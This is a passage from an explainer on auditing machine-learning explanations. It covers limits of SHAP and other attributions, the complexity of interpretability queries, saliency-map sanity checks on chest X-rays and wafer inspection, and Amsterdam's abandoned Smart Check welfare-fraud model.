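The one-query result depends on the strong assumptions that the auditor knows the model is linear and that the company returns the true closest counterfactual. A dishonest company could instead return a counterfactual that leaves the postcode unchanged, however much weight the model gives it. Yadav and colleagues therefore do not contradict Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, who assume that the auditor cannot trust the company and that the model could have almost any shape.

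### Exact attributions that still mislead

More access does not solve every problem. An auditor with the whole model could calculate its SHAP values exactly and still draw the wrong conclusion from them. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove this for any attribution method with two properties:

- Completeness: the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for this case and its average output on the background data.
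- Linearity: if the model simply adds up a separate function of each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, another widely used method.

The problem arises even in a model with only one feature. Suppose two lenders score applicants on income alone. Both give one applicant 60 points, and both have an average score of 50 on the background data. Completeness requires an attribution of +10 for income in both cases. But near her income, one lender's score rises with income and the other's falls. She therefore cannot tell from the attribution, though it is correct for both models, whether earning slightly more would help.

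Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this can happen with any attribution and any behaviour near the applicant, provided the type of model is flexible enough, as neural networks of reasonable size usually are. Suppose an auditor uses only the attributions to decide between two claims, such as "more income raises the score" and "more income lowers it". The test's sensitivity is how often it detects the second claim when that claim is true, and its specificity is how often it accepts the first claim when that one is true. In the worst case over all models of that type, the two rates add up to at most 100%, the same total as a coin flip.

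A worst case might be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. For the simple formula axⁿ − x, with a drawn at random, they found conditions under which the sign of the attribution is wrong between a quarter and half of the time. They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard data sets, five tabular and three image. They tested whether attributions could be used to infer if raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and if the model was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all of these tests. Simpler local methods, including LIME, sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images.

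SHAP can be good at choosing which features to change together even when it poorly predicts the effect of a small change in one of them. This could explain why these results seem to conflict with those of Blattner and colleagues, whose best SHAP tools clearly beat random features. Their test changed the top four features together, in a direction known to favour the applicant.

An auditor can test what a change to the input would do by making the change and checking the model's output. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many queries this takes if the output cannot change too abruptly. In one example, the auditor asks whether changing ten features by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%. About 20,000 queries detect such sensitivity over 90% of the time, with no false alarms. By their formula, one feature would need about five queries. The number of queries grows exponentially with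 the number of features, so the auditor needs a specific question about a few features.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that standard attributions can fail even on very simple functions with one group of correlated features. It also gives a positive result for scoring groups of features together, which supports treating several measures of debt as one reason.

### When an explanation rules something out

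*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025; revised November 2026) looks at several kinds of explanation together. It starts with all the models the recipient considers possible that would give the known decision. An explanation is informative if it narrows down how the model might treat other cases.

By this definition, SHAP values are uninformative if the model could be a decision tree of any depth. A SHAP value depends on the model's average output and on its output for cases that share at least one exact feature value with the applicant. A very deep tree can put any finite set of the remaining cases in tiny regions and give them any outputs without changing the applicant's SHAP values. If the recipient knows that the tree is at most three levels deep, and so has at most eight different outputs, the SHAP values do restrict the possibilities.

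Günther and colleagues find the same pattern for other methods. Gradients, which measure the effect of tiny changes to the input, are informative if they cannot vary too quickly from one case to the next. An anchor is informative for trees of any depth if its rule holds throughout its region, but not if the rule is right only 95% of the time.

Counterfactuals depend on a similar guarantee. If a lender proves that €2,000 less debt is the smallest change that would reverse a refusal, the applicant also learns that no smaller change would work. Without that proof, the applicant learns the decision for only one other application, so the counterfactual counts as uninformative unless the model is known to be simple. This definition is stricter than many applicants need, since someone who can pay off €2,000 may care only that doing so would reverse the refusal.

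Günther and colleagues suggest adding information about the model's stability to its explanations. This is probably the paper's most practical lesson for auditors, because a second auditor can easily confirm a limit on a tree's depth.

### The computing cost of exact answers

Even with a complete copy of the model, an auditor may not be able to get an answer in a reasonable time. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares how hard it is to answer exact questions about three types of model whose inputs are all yes-or-no facts.

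| Question | Decision trees | Linear models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most k facts reverse the decision? | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Does this set of facts guarantee the decision? | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Is there a set of at most k facts that guarantees it? | NP-complete | Polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| How many possible applicants with these facts would the model accept? | Polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

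"Polynomial time" means the work grows moderately as the model gets larger. For the other entries, nobody knows a method that is fast in every case, and none exists if standard assumptions such as P ≠ NP are correct. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are thought to be harder than NP-complete or coNP-complete ones, and #P-complete problems involve counting solutions.

The first question shows why linear models are easier to check. Suppose a linear model refuses an applicant who is 4 points short, and changing four different facts would add 3, 2, 1 and 1 points. The auditor adds the largest gains first and finds that the smallest number of changes that would reverse the refusal is two. In a neural network, the effect of one change can depend on the others, so this shortcut may fail and the auditor may have to try combinations. With 40 facts, there are 780 pairs and about 850 million sets of ten.

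Even readable models can be hard to analyze. Anyone can follow a decision tree's path to a decision, but finding the shortest set of facts that guarantees that decision is NP-complete. Counting the applicants a model would accept is easy for a tree but hard for a linear model. An efficient method can approximate the count for linear models, but under standard assumptions no such method exists for neural networks.

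Barceló and colleagues also show that, under further assumptions, the first question is harder to answer for networks with 36 layers than for those with six. Later papers extend the study of complexity to other models. For example, *Additive Models Explained* (2025) covers additive models, and *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) covers combinations of models such as random forests.

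### Why a particular model may be easier

These hardness results all concern the worst case in a large class of models, whereas an auditor has one model of a fixed size. A model with 12 yes-or-no inputs has 4,096 possible combinations of inputs, and a computer can check them all, whatever the type of model. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge that their worst-case analysis may not reflect how hard a model is to interpret in practice.

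*The Complexity of Auditing Disclosure-Robust Defeasible Explanations* (Li, 2026) studies decisions that can change as more facts come to light. In one example, a lender approves an applicant with a stable income and low debt, rejects her if a recent default emerges, and approves her again if she has a verified guarantor. Income and debt explain the first approval but do not ensure that it will last. Together, stable income, low debt and a verified guarantor ensure approval, because learning about the default would no longer change the decision.

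For an approved applicant, finding the smallest set of facts with this guarantee is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, as hard as the hardest yes-or-no question about neural networks in Barceló's comparison. But when Li audited decision trees trained on credit, income and medical data, the smallest sets had only two to four facts, and an exact search was practical. The trees had limited depth and the data had at most 12 yes-or-no features, so the results do not show that the search would work for a large network. On problems built to be difficult, the smallest sets grew in proportion to the number of features.

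Checking whether a set of facts always leads to refusal is coNP-complete for neural networks, but an auditor can estimate how often exceptions occur by testing randomly chosen realistic applications with those facts. If the model refuses all 300 applications in a sample, the auditor can be about 95% confident that exceptions make up less than 1% of such applications. This method needs only black-box access, and the number of queries does not depend on the network's size. It also needs a reliable source of realistic applications, which becomes harder to find as the list of facts gets longer.

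## Whether heat maps on chest X-rays are repeatable

Explanations of image classifiers are usually pictures. A saliency map, or heat map, highlights the pixels that most affect the classifier's output. A radiologist whose software reports pneumonia might see the X-ray with a red patch over the lower left lung. If the vendor retrains the network and the patch moves to the other lung, she needs to know whether the network now uses different evidence or the map never reliably showed what evidence it used.

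### Computing a heat map

The simplest method calculates a gradient for each pixel, which is how fast the output changes as the pixel changes. If brightening a pixel by 0.01 raises the network's pneumonia score by 0.002, the gradient there is 0.2. The resulting maps tend to look speckled, and several methods modify them:

- SmoothGrad adds random noise to the image many times and averages the maps.
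- Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one.
- Guided Backpropagation discards negative gradients while working back through the network.
- XRAI divides the image into regions and ranks whole regions.

Grad-CAM uses the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. Each filter in that layer produces a coarse grid, called a feature map, showing where in the image its pattern appears. Grad-CAM gives each feature map a weight and adds them up:

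αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

Heat map = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

Here y is the score for the diagnosis, Aᵏ is feature map k, Z is the number of cells in the grid, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose there are two feature maps with weights of 0.5 and −0.25. In a cell where their values are 3 and 2, the heat is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1. In a cell where they are 0 and 4, the sum is −1, so the heat is zero. The software then stretches the grid to the size of the image, which makes Grad-CAM maps look smooth even if the network relied on a fine detail.

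### Erasing what the network learned

For the main check in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Julius Adebayo and colleagues erased a network's training gradually:

1. Compute the heat map for an image using the trained network.
2. Replace the weights in the layer nearest the output with random numbers, and compute the map again for the same image.
3. Do the same for the next layer down, and continue until every weight is random.
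4. At each stage, measure how similar the new map is to the original.

Everything a network learns in training is stored in its parameters. Once they are all randomized, only the image, the network's architecture and the heat-map formula can shape the map. If a method still produces the same map, that map cannot reflect what the network learned.

A second check retrains the network on images with shuffled labels. The network can memorise these labels, but it does no better than guessing on new images. If a method's heat maps barely change after this retraining, the method cannot be explaining the relationship between images and diagnoses.

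Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed these checks. Guided Backpropagation failed, as did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Guided Backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. It multiplies gradients by the image, so the outline of a bird stayed visible after Adebayo and colleagues randomized several layers. But the signs of the pixel scores were scrambled, and the rank correlation with the original map fell to about zero when they took signs into account. Two auditors could therefore reach opposite verdicts if only one of them kept the signs.

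### Four tests on two sets of X-rays

Arun, Gaw and colleagues, including Adebayo, brought this check to radiology and added three other tests in *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2021). The detailed scores are in a preprint by Arun, Gaw and colleagues, *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020).

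The researchers used 10,675 X-rays from a data set on pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) and 14,863 from one on pneumonia, both with the abnormal areas marked. They trained two common types of network, InceptionV3 and DenseNet121, to detect each condition and compared eight kinds of heat map.

- **Location:** The map should highlight the marked area and little else. To pass, it had to beat a fixed picture, the average of all the marked areas in the training and validation images.
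- **Weight randomisation:** After randomising every weight, the new map had to be less similar to the original than the maps of two randomly chosen X-rays were to each other.
- **Repeatability:** Two separately trained copies of InceptionV3 had to produce similar maps for the same X-ray.
- **Reproducibility:** InceptionV3 and DenseNet121 had to produce similar maps for the same X-ray.

The last three tests measured similarity with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images and 0 for images with no structure in common. The pass mark for repeatability and reproducibility was 0.5. Each cell in this table gives the result for pneumothorax first, then pneumonia.

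| Method | Location | Randomisation | Repeatability | Reproducibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Fail / fail | Fail / pass | Fail / fail | Fail / fail |
| SmoothGrad | Fail / fail | Fail / pass | Fail / fail | Fail / fail |
| Integrated Gradients | Fail / fail | Fail / fail | Fail / fail | Fail / fail |
| Smoothed Integrated Gradients | Fail / fail | Fail / pass | Fail / fail | Fail / fail |
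| Grad-CAM | Fail / fail | Pass / pass | Fail / pass | Fail / pass |
| XRAI | Pass / pass | Fail / fail | Pass / pass | Fail / pass |
| Guided Backpropagation | Fail / fail | Pass / pass | Fail / pass | Fail / fail |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Fail / fail | Pass / pass | Pass / pass | Fail / pass |

No method passed all four tests on either data set. Among the heat maps, XRAI was the best at locating the abnormality, scoring 0.224 for pneumothorax and 0.519 for pneumonia on a scale from 0 to 1. The fixed average picture scored 0.142 and 0.465. Networks trained to locate the abnormality did better than any heat map, scoring 0.404 and 0.596.

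Arun and colleagues use "repeatability" in an unusual sense. They trained a new network, which in measurement science terms changed the object being measured. Running Grad-CAM twice on the same network and image gives the same map, because the calculation involves no randomness.

The 0.5 pass mark is also hard to interpret. XRAI passed the repeatability test for pneumothorax with an average similarity of 0.643, but its maps of two randomly chosen X-rays, made with a single network, had an average similarity of 0.631. So retraining the network changed a patient's map almost as much as switching to another patient. XRAI's repeatability was much more convincing for pneumonia, at 0.836 compared with 0.646 for random pairs. SmoothGrad scored lower for repeatability than for random pairs on both data sets.

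Some of the randomisation results were very close to the limit for passing. On the pneumothorax images, Grad-CAM passed with a similarity of 0.430 against a limit of 0.435, while the plain gradient failed with 0.250 against a limit of 0.239. Guided Backpropagation passed by 0.004, and only once the last layer had become random. These margins are tiny compared with the variation between images. Plain gradients had passed and Guided Backpropagation had failed in a 2018 version of the same basic check, which used different images and a different pass mark.

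The randomisation test also conflicts with the location scores. XRAI located both conditions significantly better with a trained network than with a random one, so its maps must have depended on the trained weights. But it failed the test on both data sets, which Arun and colleagues took to mean that the maps did not depend on those weights. The maps probably looked alike with trained and random weights because XRAI divides the image into regions. On the pneumonia images, SmoothGrad passed the test, but its maps located pneumonia better with a random network than with the trained one.

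### Criticism of the randomisation check

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) had already questioned what the check measures, arguing in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the result depends on the images. If the only object in a picture is a handwritten digit, an accurate map for a trained network will highlight the digit, and a map for a random network might do so too. Researchers could then learn little about the method from the similarity between the two maps.

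Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks where the maps from a trained and an untrained network should differ. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the correct label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted just the espresso with the trained network but both objects with the untrained one. The method, which had failed in 2018, therefore passed, although they relied on example images instead of a numerical score.

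Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found two further problems. One is that noise can score very well on the check. A method that returned random dots each time would produce very different maps before and after randomisation, and so would pass without explaining anything. Plain gradients in deep networks behave somewhat like noise, which may be why they do well.

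The other problem is that a network with randomised upper layers still has its trained lower layers. If the lower layers ignore a plain background, the upper layers cannot respond to it, whatever their weights. An accurate map should therefore leave the background blank both before and after randomisation. Some networks also have connections that skip layers, so randomising one layer can leave the output largely unchanged.

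Binder and colleagues compared the randomisation check with a test that blurs the highlighted patches and measures how far the network's score falls. On 1,000 everyday photographs, Guided Backpropagation clearly beat plain gradients and Integrated Gradients in the blurring test but did worse than both in the randomisation check. The researchers recommend using the randomisation check only to establish whether the weights affect the map at all, not to rank the methods that pass it.

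None of these critics rejects the original principle that a method cannot explain what a network learned if its maps do not depend on the network's weights for any kind of image. But a similarity score from one data set is weak evidence that a method has this fault, and passing the test does little to show that the method is accurate.

### A 2026 audit of industrial inspection

By 2026, researchers were more often testing a heat map together with the network it explained. Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, studied networks that sort silicon wafers by their pattern of defects. Their data set has 172,950 labelled wafer maps in nine classes. They propose this audit sequence:

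1. State what the explanation is for, such as locating defects or helping a person review the decision.
2. Measure how accurately the network classifies images.
3. Choose a heat-map method that suits how the network reaches its output.
4. Test the heat map by removing or adding the pixels it ranks highest.
5. Repeat the test with several controls.
6. If the heat map fails, find out why before deciding how to use it.

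For step 3, Jia and colleagues choose a heat-map method based on whether the network keeps a spatial grid until its last stage. Convolutional networks do, so Grad-CAM suits them. A Vision Transformer (ViT) cuts the image into patches, passes information between them using weights called attention, and then classifies the image from a single summary vector. For ViTs they use Attention Rollout, which combines the attention weights from all layers to estimate how much each patch contributed. The Swin Transformer also uses attention but keeps a spatial grid, so they use Grad-CAM for it.

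The main test in step 4 deletes pixels in order of importance and tracks the probability the network assigns to its original answer. The deletion score is the average of that probability over the whole process. A low score is better because it means the probability fell quickly.

The first control deletes pixels in random order. The second is RISE, which needs only black-box access. It hides random parts of each image 4,000 times and gives more importance to the areas that were visible when the network was confident. The third control replaces deleted pixels with a blurred version of the image instead of zeros. The deletion scores in this table are from one trained copy of each network.

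| Network and heat map | Balanced accuracy | Heat map | Random order | RISE | Heat map, blurred pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Grad-CAM | 90% | 0.486 | 0.498 | 0.091 | 0.559 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 90% | 0.544 | 0.508 | 0.130 | 0.681 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 82% | 0.440 | 0.475 | 0.096 | 0.700 |
| ViT-Tiny, Attention Rollout | 80% | 0.221 | 0.480 | 0.093 | 0.693 |

Grad-CAM did no better than random order on the two convolutional networks, although it was supposedly the right method for them. On ResNet18, it highlighted nearly the same area in the upper left of every wafer, whatever the defect. DenseNet121 was equally accurate, but the highlighted area was usually in a lower corner. An engineer who saw only one of these maps might find it plausible.

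Attention Rollout did much better on the ViT, and the method itself seems to be the reason. When Jia and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to the same network, the deletion score rose to 0.492, about the same as random order, which is good evidence that Grad-CAM did not suit that network. The evidence that it suits the other three networks is much weaker, at least on wafers. The images were only 64 pixels wide and Swin-Tiny's final grid had four cells, so Grad-CAM could not have shown much detail.

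RISE had the best scores for all four networks. It had an advantage because it builds its maps by setting pixels to zero, as the test does. Its results still show that the convolutional networks relied on particular pixels that another method could find.

Blurring the deleted pixels instead of setting them to zero moved Attention Rollout from first place to third in the ranking. Zero means background on these wafer maps, so setting a defect to zero removes it, while blurring may leave part of it behind. Zero is the more sensible choice here, but two auditors who chose differently would recommend different heat maps.

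The ranking also changed on a second data set of 5,354 photographs of products such as carpets and metal nuts. Grad-CAM on ResNet18 now had the best deletion score of the paired methods, and Attention Rollout had the worst. RISE did worse than Grad-CAM on all three networks with a spatial grid. Attention Rollout's maps overlapped most with the real defects, even though they were the worst guide to what the network used. Jia and colleagues tested only one trained copy of each network on these photographs and treat the results as exploratory.

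The audit's scores on the wafers were much more repeatable than its conclusions. When Jia and colleagues trained three copies of each network, the average deletion score for each type varied little, and the ranking stayed the same. An auditor who followed their written settings would probably get similar numbers, but changing the replacement pixels or the product under inspection might produce different ones.

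### Recent tests on medical images

Recent medical studies have found similar problems, though not in every case. *Balancing misclassification errors in image-based inference using problem domain semantics* (2025) compared heat maps with areas that experts had marked on chest X-rays. The overlap varied substantially across five training runs that differed only in their random starting weights. The networks' accuracy also varied, which may explain why some of the maps changed.

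Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested whether a hospital could catch a classifier's mistakes by checking if the heat map highlights the relevant part of the chest. They trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer on X-rays from one hospital, then examined 303,768 decisions per model at that hospital and two other sites, in the US and Vietnam.

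Grad-CAM located at most 57.5% of findings, compared with 88.8% for radiologists. Adding the heat maps to the model's own confidence never improved error detection by more than 0.011, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For the convolutional network, the relationship between a well-placed heat map and a correct answer reversed from one hospital to another, so a rule based on the first hospital's heat maps would have made error detection worse at the second. Chapagai and colleagues recommend monitoring the model's confidence instead of its heat maps.

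*Attention Without Grounding* (2026) is more favourable to ordinary classifiers. It tests whether the heat map overlaps with the marked abnormality more than with misplaced boxes, whether the heat map matches radiologists' outlines, and whether covering the highlighted patches changes the model's output. Every medical vision-language model it tested (a model that handles both images and text) failed at least one of these tests, while the control classifiers, trained on chest X-rays, passed all three. Heat maps can therefore pass a demanding audit, but a good result for a classifier does not mean that a newer kind of model will also pass.

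*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study of breast MRI scans, warns that covering part of an image by replacing its pixels with a fixed value can distort the results. For a vision transformer, it recommends blocking attention to those patches instead, a method medical researchers do not yet commonly use.

### Finding the cause of a failed test

A failed repeatability test does not by itself show that the heat maps are wrong, because two networks may use different evidence, as retrained credit models may. Arun and colleagues acknowledge that two models need not have the same explanation, even if they perform equally well. Their InceptionV3 and DenseNet121 networks were about equally accurate, but Arun and colleagues did not test whether the two relied on the same parts of an X-ray.

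In an invented example, two networks detect pneumothorax equally well, and both give the same X-ray a 90% probability of showing it. The first network's heat map highlights a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat the condition, while the second's highlights the edge of the collapsed lung. To test whether each network relies on the area its map highlights, an auditor covers each area in turn and runs both networks again.

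| Area covered | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90% | 90% |
| Chest tube | 30% | 88% |
| Edge of the lung | 87% | 35% |

Both heat maps are accurate here, and they differ because the networks use different evidence. It was a mistake to assume that equally accurate networks must use the same evidence. The first network has a serious fault. It relies on the tube, so it could miss a collapsed lung in a patient who has not yet been treated. Its heat map correctly shows this reliance, but would fail the location test for highlighting the tube instead of the lung.

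If covering the tube had barely affected either network, the first heat map would probably be wrong. This is closer to what happened with the wafers, where two equally accurate networks had different Grad-CAM maps and neither map beat random order. The auditor should also cover an unrelated area of the same size and try more than one way of covering it, in case the network is reacting only to an unnatural image.

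Arun and colleagues recommend using a network trained to locate abnormalities if the doctor wants to know their location. This is sensible because radiologists can check the network's output against the X-ray. But that output does not explain the classifier's decision, because the locating network could outline the collapsed lung perfectly while the classifier relied on the tube.

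## Amsterdam's welfare model, built to be readable

An auditor of a chest X-ray classifier has to check both the network and the heat map that is supposed to explain it. If people can read the model itself, there is no separate explanation to check. Amsterdam built such a model, Smart Check, to flag welfare applications for investigation. Anyone with a copy could work out exactly how it had scored an applicant. The city abandoned it in 2023 after a short pilot because the model was no better than caseworkers at finding faulty applications and still seemed biased.

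### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

The best-known argument for readable models is Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). Rudin uses "explanation" for a second model meant to reproduce most of a black box's behaviour. She argues that an explanation can never be completely faithful, because it would then equal the original model and make it unnecessary. If the explanation agrees with the black box 90% of the time, it is wrong for one person in ten, and it doesn't show which people those are.

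A second model can also predict the original model's outputs well while relying on different factors. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica modelled COMPAS scores with a formula that included race, and claimed that COMPAS depends on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race, because age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data.

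She also calls it a myth that accuracy necessarily requires a black box, particularly for tables of meaningful facts. A learned model with three rules predicts an arrest within two years for:

- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences
- anyone with more than three prior offences

It predicts no arrest for everyone else. On data from Broward County, Florida, it was about as accurate as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 factors. If staff mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 factors contain at least one error.

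Rudin accepts that interpretable models can take more computing and subject knowledge to build, and that a company can hardly charge for a model made of three public rules. She therefore suggests banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. Her weaker proposal would require organisations that introduce black boxes to report the accuracy of interpretable alternatives.

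Rudin's argument about fidelity does not cover every kind of explanation. A counterfactual such as "You would have got the loan with €2,000 less debt" can be exactly true without reproducing the rest of the lender's model. Her objection to such counterfactuals is instead that they can leave out circumstances the database doesn't record.

*No silver bullet* argues that interpretable models need explaining too. Suppose a decision tree flags an applicant who has four addresses, no savings and no earlier benefits. The tree might have flagged her even if she had savings, but a person reading the path could easily miss this. A computer can quickly remove such unnecessary conditions from the path.

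### How an explainable boosting machine works

Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine (EBM), a type of model from Microsoft Research that *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes as a simple sum of feature contributions. In full, the sum is:

total = β₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

β₀ is a starting value, and each fᵢ is a learned curve for one feature. Each fᵢⱼ covers a pair of features whose joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects, and an EBM normally has only a few of these. Training builds each curve from many small decision trees that use only that feature, so the curve can bend or jump to fit the data. For a yes-or-no prediction, the model converts the total into a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−total)).

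This invented applicant has three features and one pair term.

| Term | Applicant's value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | | −0.20 |
| Addresses on file | 4 | +0.45 |
| Assets | €3,000 | −0.15 |
| Earlier benefits | None | +0.10 |
| Addresses and earlier benefits together | 4 and none | +0.20 |
| Total | | +0.40 |

A total of 0.40 gives a score of 0.60, so Smart Check, which flagged scores above 0.56, would flag her. With a single address, if the address curve gives −0.10 and the pair term is zero, her total would be −0.35 and her score 0.41, below the cut-off.

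Two auditors with the same model file would read off the same contributions, without random sampling or the background data that SHAP needs for credit models. The address curve also shows what would happen with two or three addresses, which a single SHAP value does not. The pair term belongs to two features, so a notice that ranks the reasons needs a rule for dividing it between them.

The reading is exact for only one version of the model. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) points out that additive models can be about equally accurate yet have visibly different curves.

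### What Amsterdam built

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw reported on it in 2025. MIT Technology Review's account is available from the Pulitzer Center as *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* contains the technical analysis.

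When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker decides whether to pass the application to investigators. Investigators can demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit the home, and in more than half of cases they find nothing wrong. The city wanted Smart Check to do the first screening, so that investigators would bother fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases. According to the city's entry in the Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, one employee would check each flag, a second would investigate, and a third would decide on the benefit.

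The model was trained on 3,400 past investigations and used 15 features, including assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes.

The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project, but the Participation Council, a 15-member committee representing welfare recipients, did not. The city reduced the number of features and dropped age after hearing the council's objections. In March 2022 the council nevertheless wrote that the experiment affected fundamental rights and should stop. It considered the algorithm disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

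### The bias before and after correction

The city tested the original model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff reinvestigated the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the original model.

| Measure | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 17.7% | 13.7% |
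| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 33.3% | 39.6% |

The first three measures suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, and the last suggests bias against Dutch ones. The city chose to equalise wrongful flags as a share of each whole group, to spread needless investigations evenly. By that measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch ones. Applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely than women.

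Unusually, the city also tested its caseworkers. They had the opposite tendency, wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often.

To correct the model, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases worth investigating, it gave less weight to those of people with a non-Western nationality and more to those of people with a Western nationality. It did the reverse for the other cases. The retrained model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of the two groups. In internal tests, it was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

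Lighthouse Reports found that other gaps grew, namely the difference between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the share of flags that were wrong, and the disadvantage for full-time parents. Some of the conflict between the measures follows from arithmetic. If 100 people in each of two equally large groups are wrongly flagged, the burden on the groups is equal. But if 400 people in the first group and 530 in the second needed no investigation, those people's risk of being wrongly flagged is 25% in the first group and 19% in the second.

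### The live pilot

In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the corrected model. It flagged more people for investigation than the old process and was hardly any better at picking out applications that deserved it. The bias had also reversed. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were more likely than non-Dutch applicants.

The model may have flagged too many people because staff had labelled more than half of the training cases as worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. A model trained on such a sample will tend to score ordinary applicants too high. Raising the cut-off would have reduced the number of flags. Lighthouse Reports had no comparable explanation for the reversed bias. Chance may have contributed, since there were only 1,600 applications.

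The accounts conflict on whether the pilot allowed a fair comparison with caseworkers. In the Pulitzer Center version, a human reviewed the same applications as the model, while Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced manual screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. The sources also disagree on the pilot's dates, which are April to July in the Algorithm Register and June to August in the Lighthouse analysis.

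Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023. He later said he would have found it hard to justify an algorithm that had shown enormous bias. The project manager, Paul de Koning, had wanted about 12 more months of testing, but accepted that the city could not be sure the model did not discriminate. The city put the cost at roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. It then went back to relying on its caseworkers, although its own tests had found them biased too.

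### What the readable structure revealed

The reporters could invent a welfare applicant and see how Smart Check would score each fact about her. An auditor could do the same for a real applicant and check whether a stated reason had raised her score by the stated amount. That would settle the kind of dispute CK had with the credit agency in Austria, provided the city had kept the model version and the applicant's data.

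The curves did not reveal the bias. Smart Check had no curve for nationality, yet it wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often. Detecting this bias required the outcomes and nationalities of many real applicants, as it would for a black box.

An additive model does make it easier to find where a gap comes from. Suppose the address curve adds an average of 0.30 to the totals of non-Dutch applicants and 0.10 to those of Dutch applicants. Addresses then account for exactly 0.20 of the difference between the groups' average totals. The city could decide whether having several addresses is a fair reason for suspicion and, if not, retrain the model without that feature.

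It is harder to tell whether the labels were sound. Based on the figures for the original model, city staff appear to have labelled about 60% of the non-Dutch group as worth investigating, compared with 47% of the Dutch group. Non-Dutch applicants may really have made more errors, perhaps because the forms were in Dutch, or staff may have been quicker to suspect them. The curves can't show which, because the same labels would produce the same curves in either case. The city admitted that its labelling was open to subjective interpretation. An auditor could test the labels by having new reviewers judge a sample of old cases without seeing the applicants' nationalities.

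Some objections concerned the system's purpose. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, questioned whether a government may use past data to judge what its citizens will do. He also suggested building an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but don't claim it. *Understanding the Affordances and Constraints of Explainable AI in Safety-Critical Contexts*, a case study of a black-box fraud model in another large Dutch welfare system, argues that explanations should cover the whole decision-making system, including the institutions around the model.

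The audit was also less repeatable than the model. Data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so Lighthouse Reports sent the city tests to run and received totals for eight demographic splits. This is a promising way to audit private data, though the auditor has to trust the data holder's results. The city could not recreate its own training and test sets. Its new results for the corrected model also differed from its earlier bias report by more than rounding could explain, although the overall findings were the same.

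The public documentation is also out of date. The city's entry in the Algorithm Register, last changed in September 2025, lists Smart Check as out of use but still includes the claims that the model selects applications better than staff do and treats most groups more equally than the existing process.

### A test for inherent explainability

Calling a model an "explainable boosting machine" does not prove that people can understand it. Merry and colleagues propose a criterion for deciding when a model really is inherently explainable. An auditor would apply it as follows:

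1. Draw the model as a network of inputs, calculations and outputs.
2. Divide it into parts, and give each part a claim about what it does and evidence for that claim.
3. Check that these parts cover the whole model.
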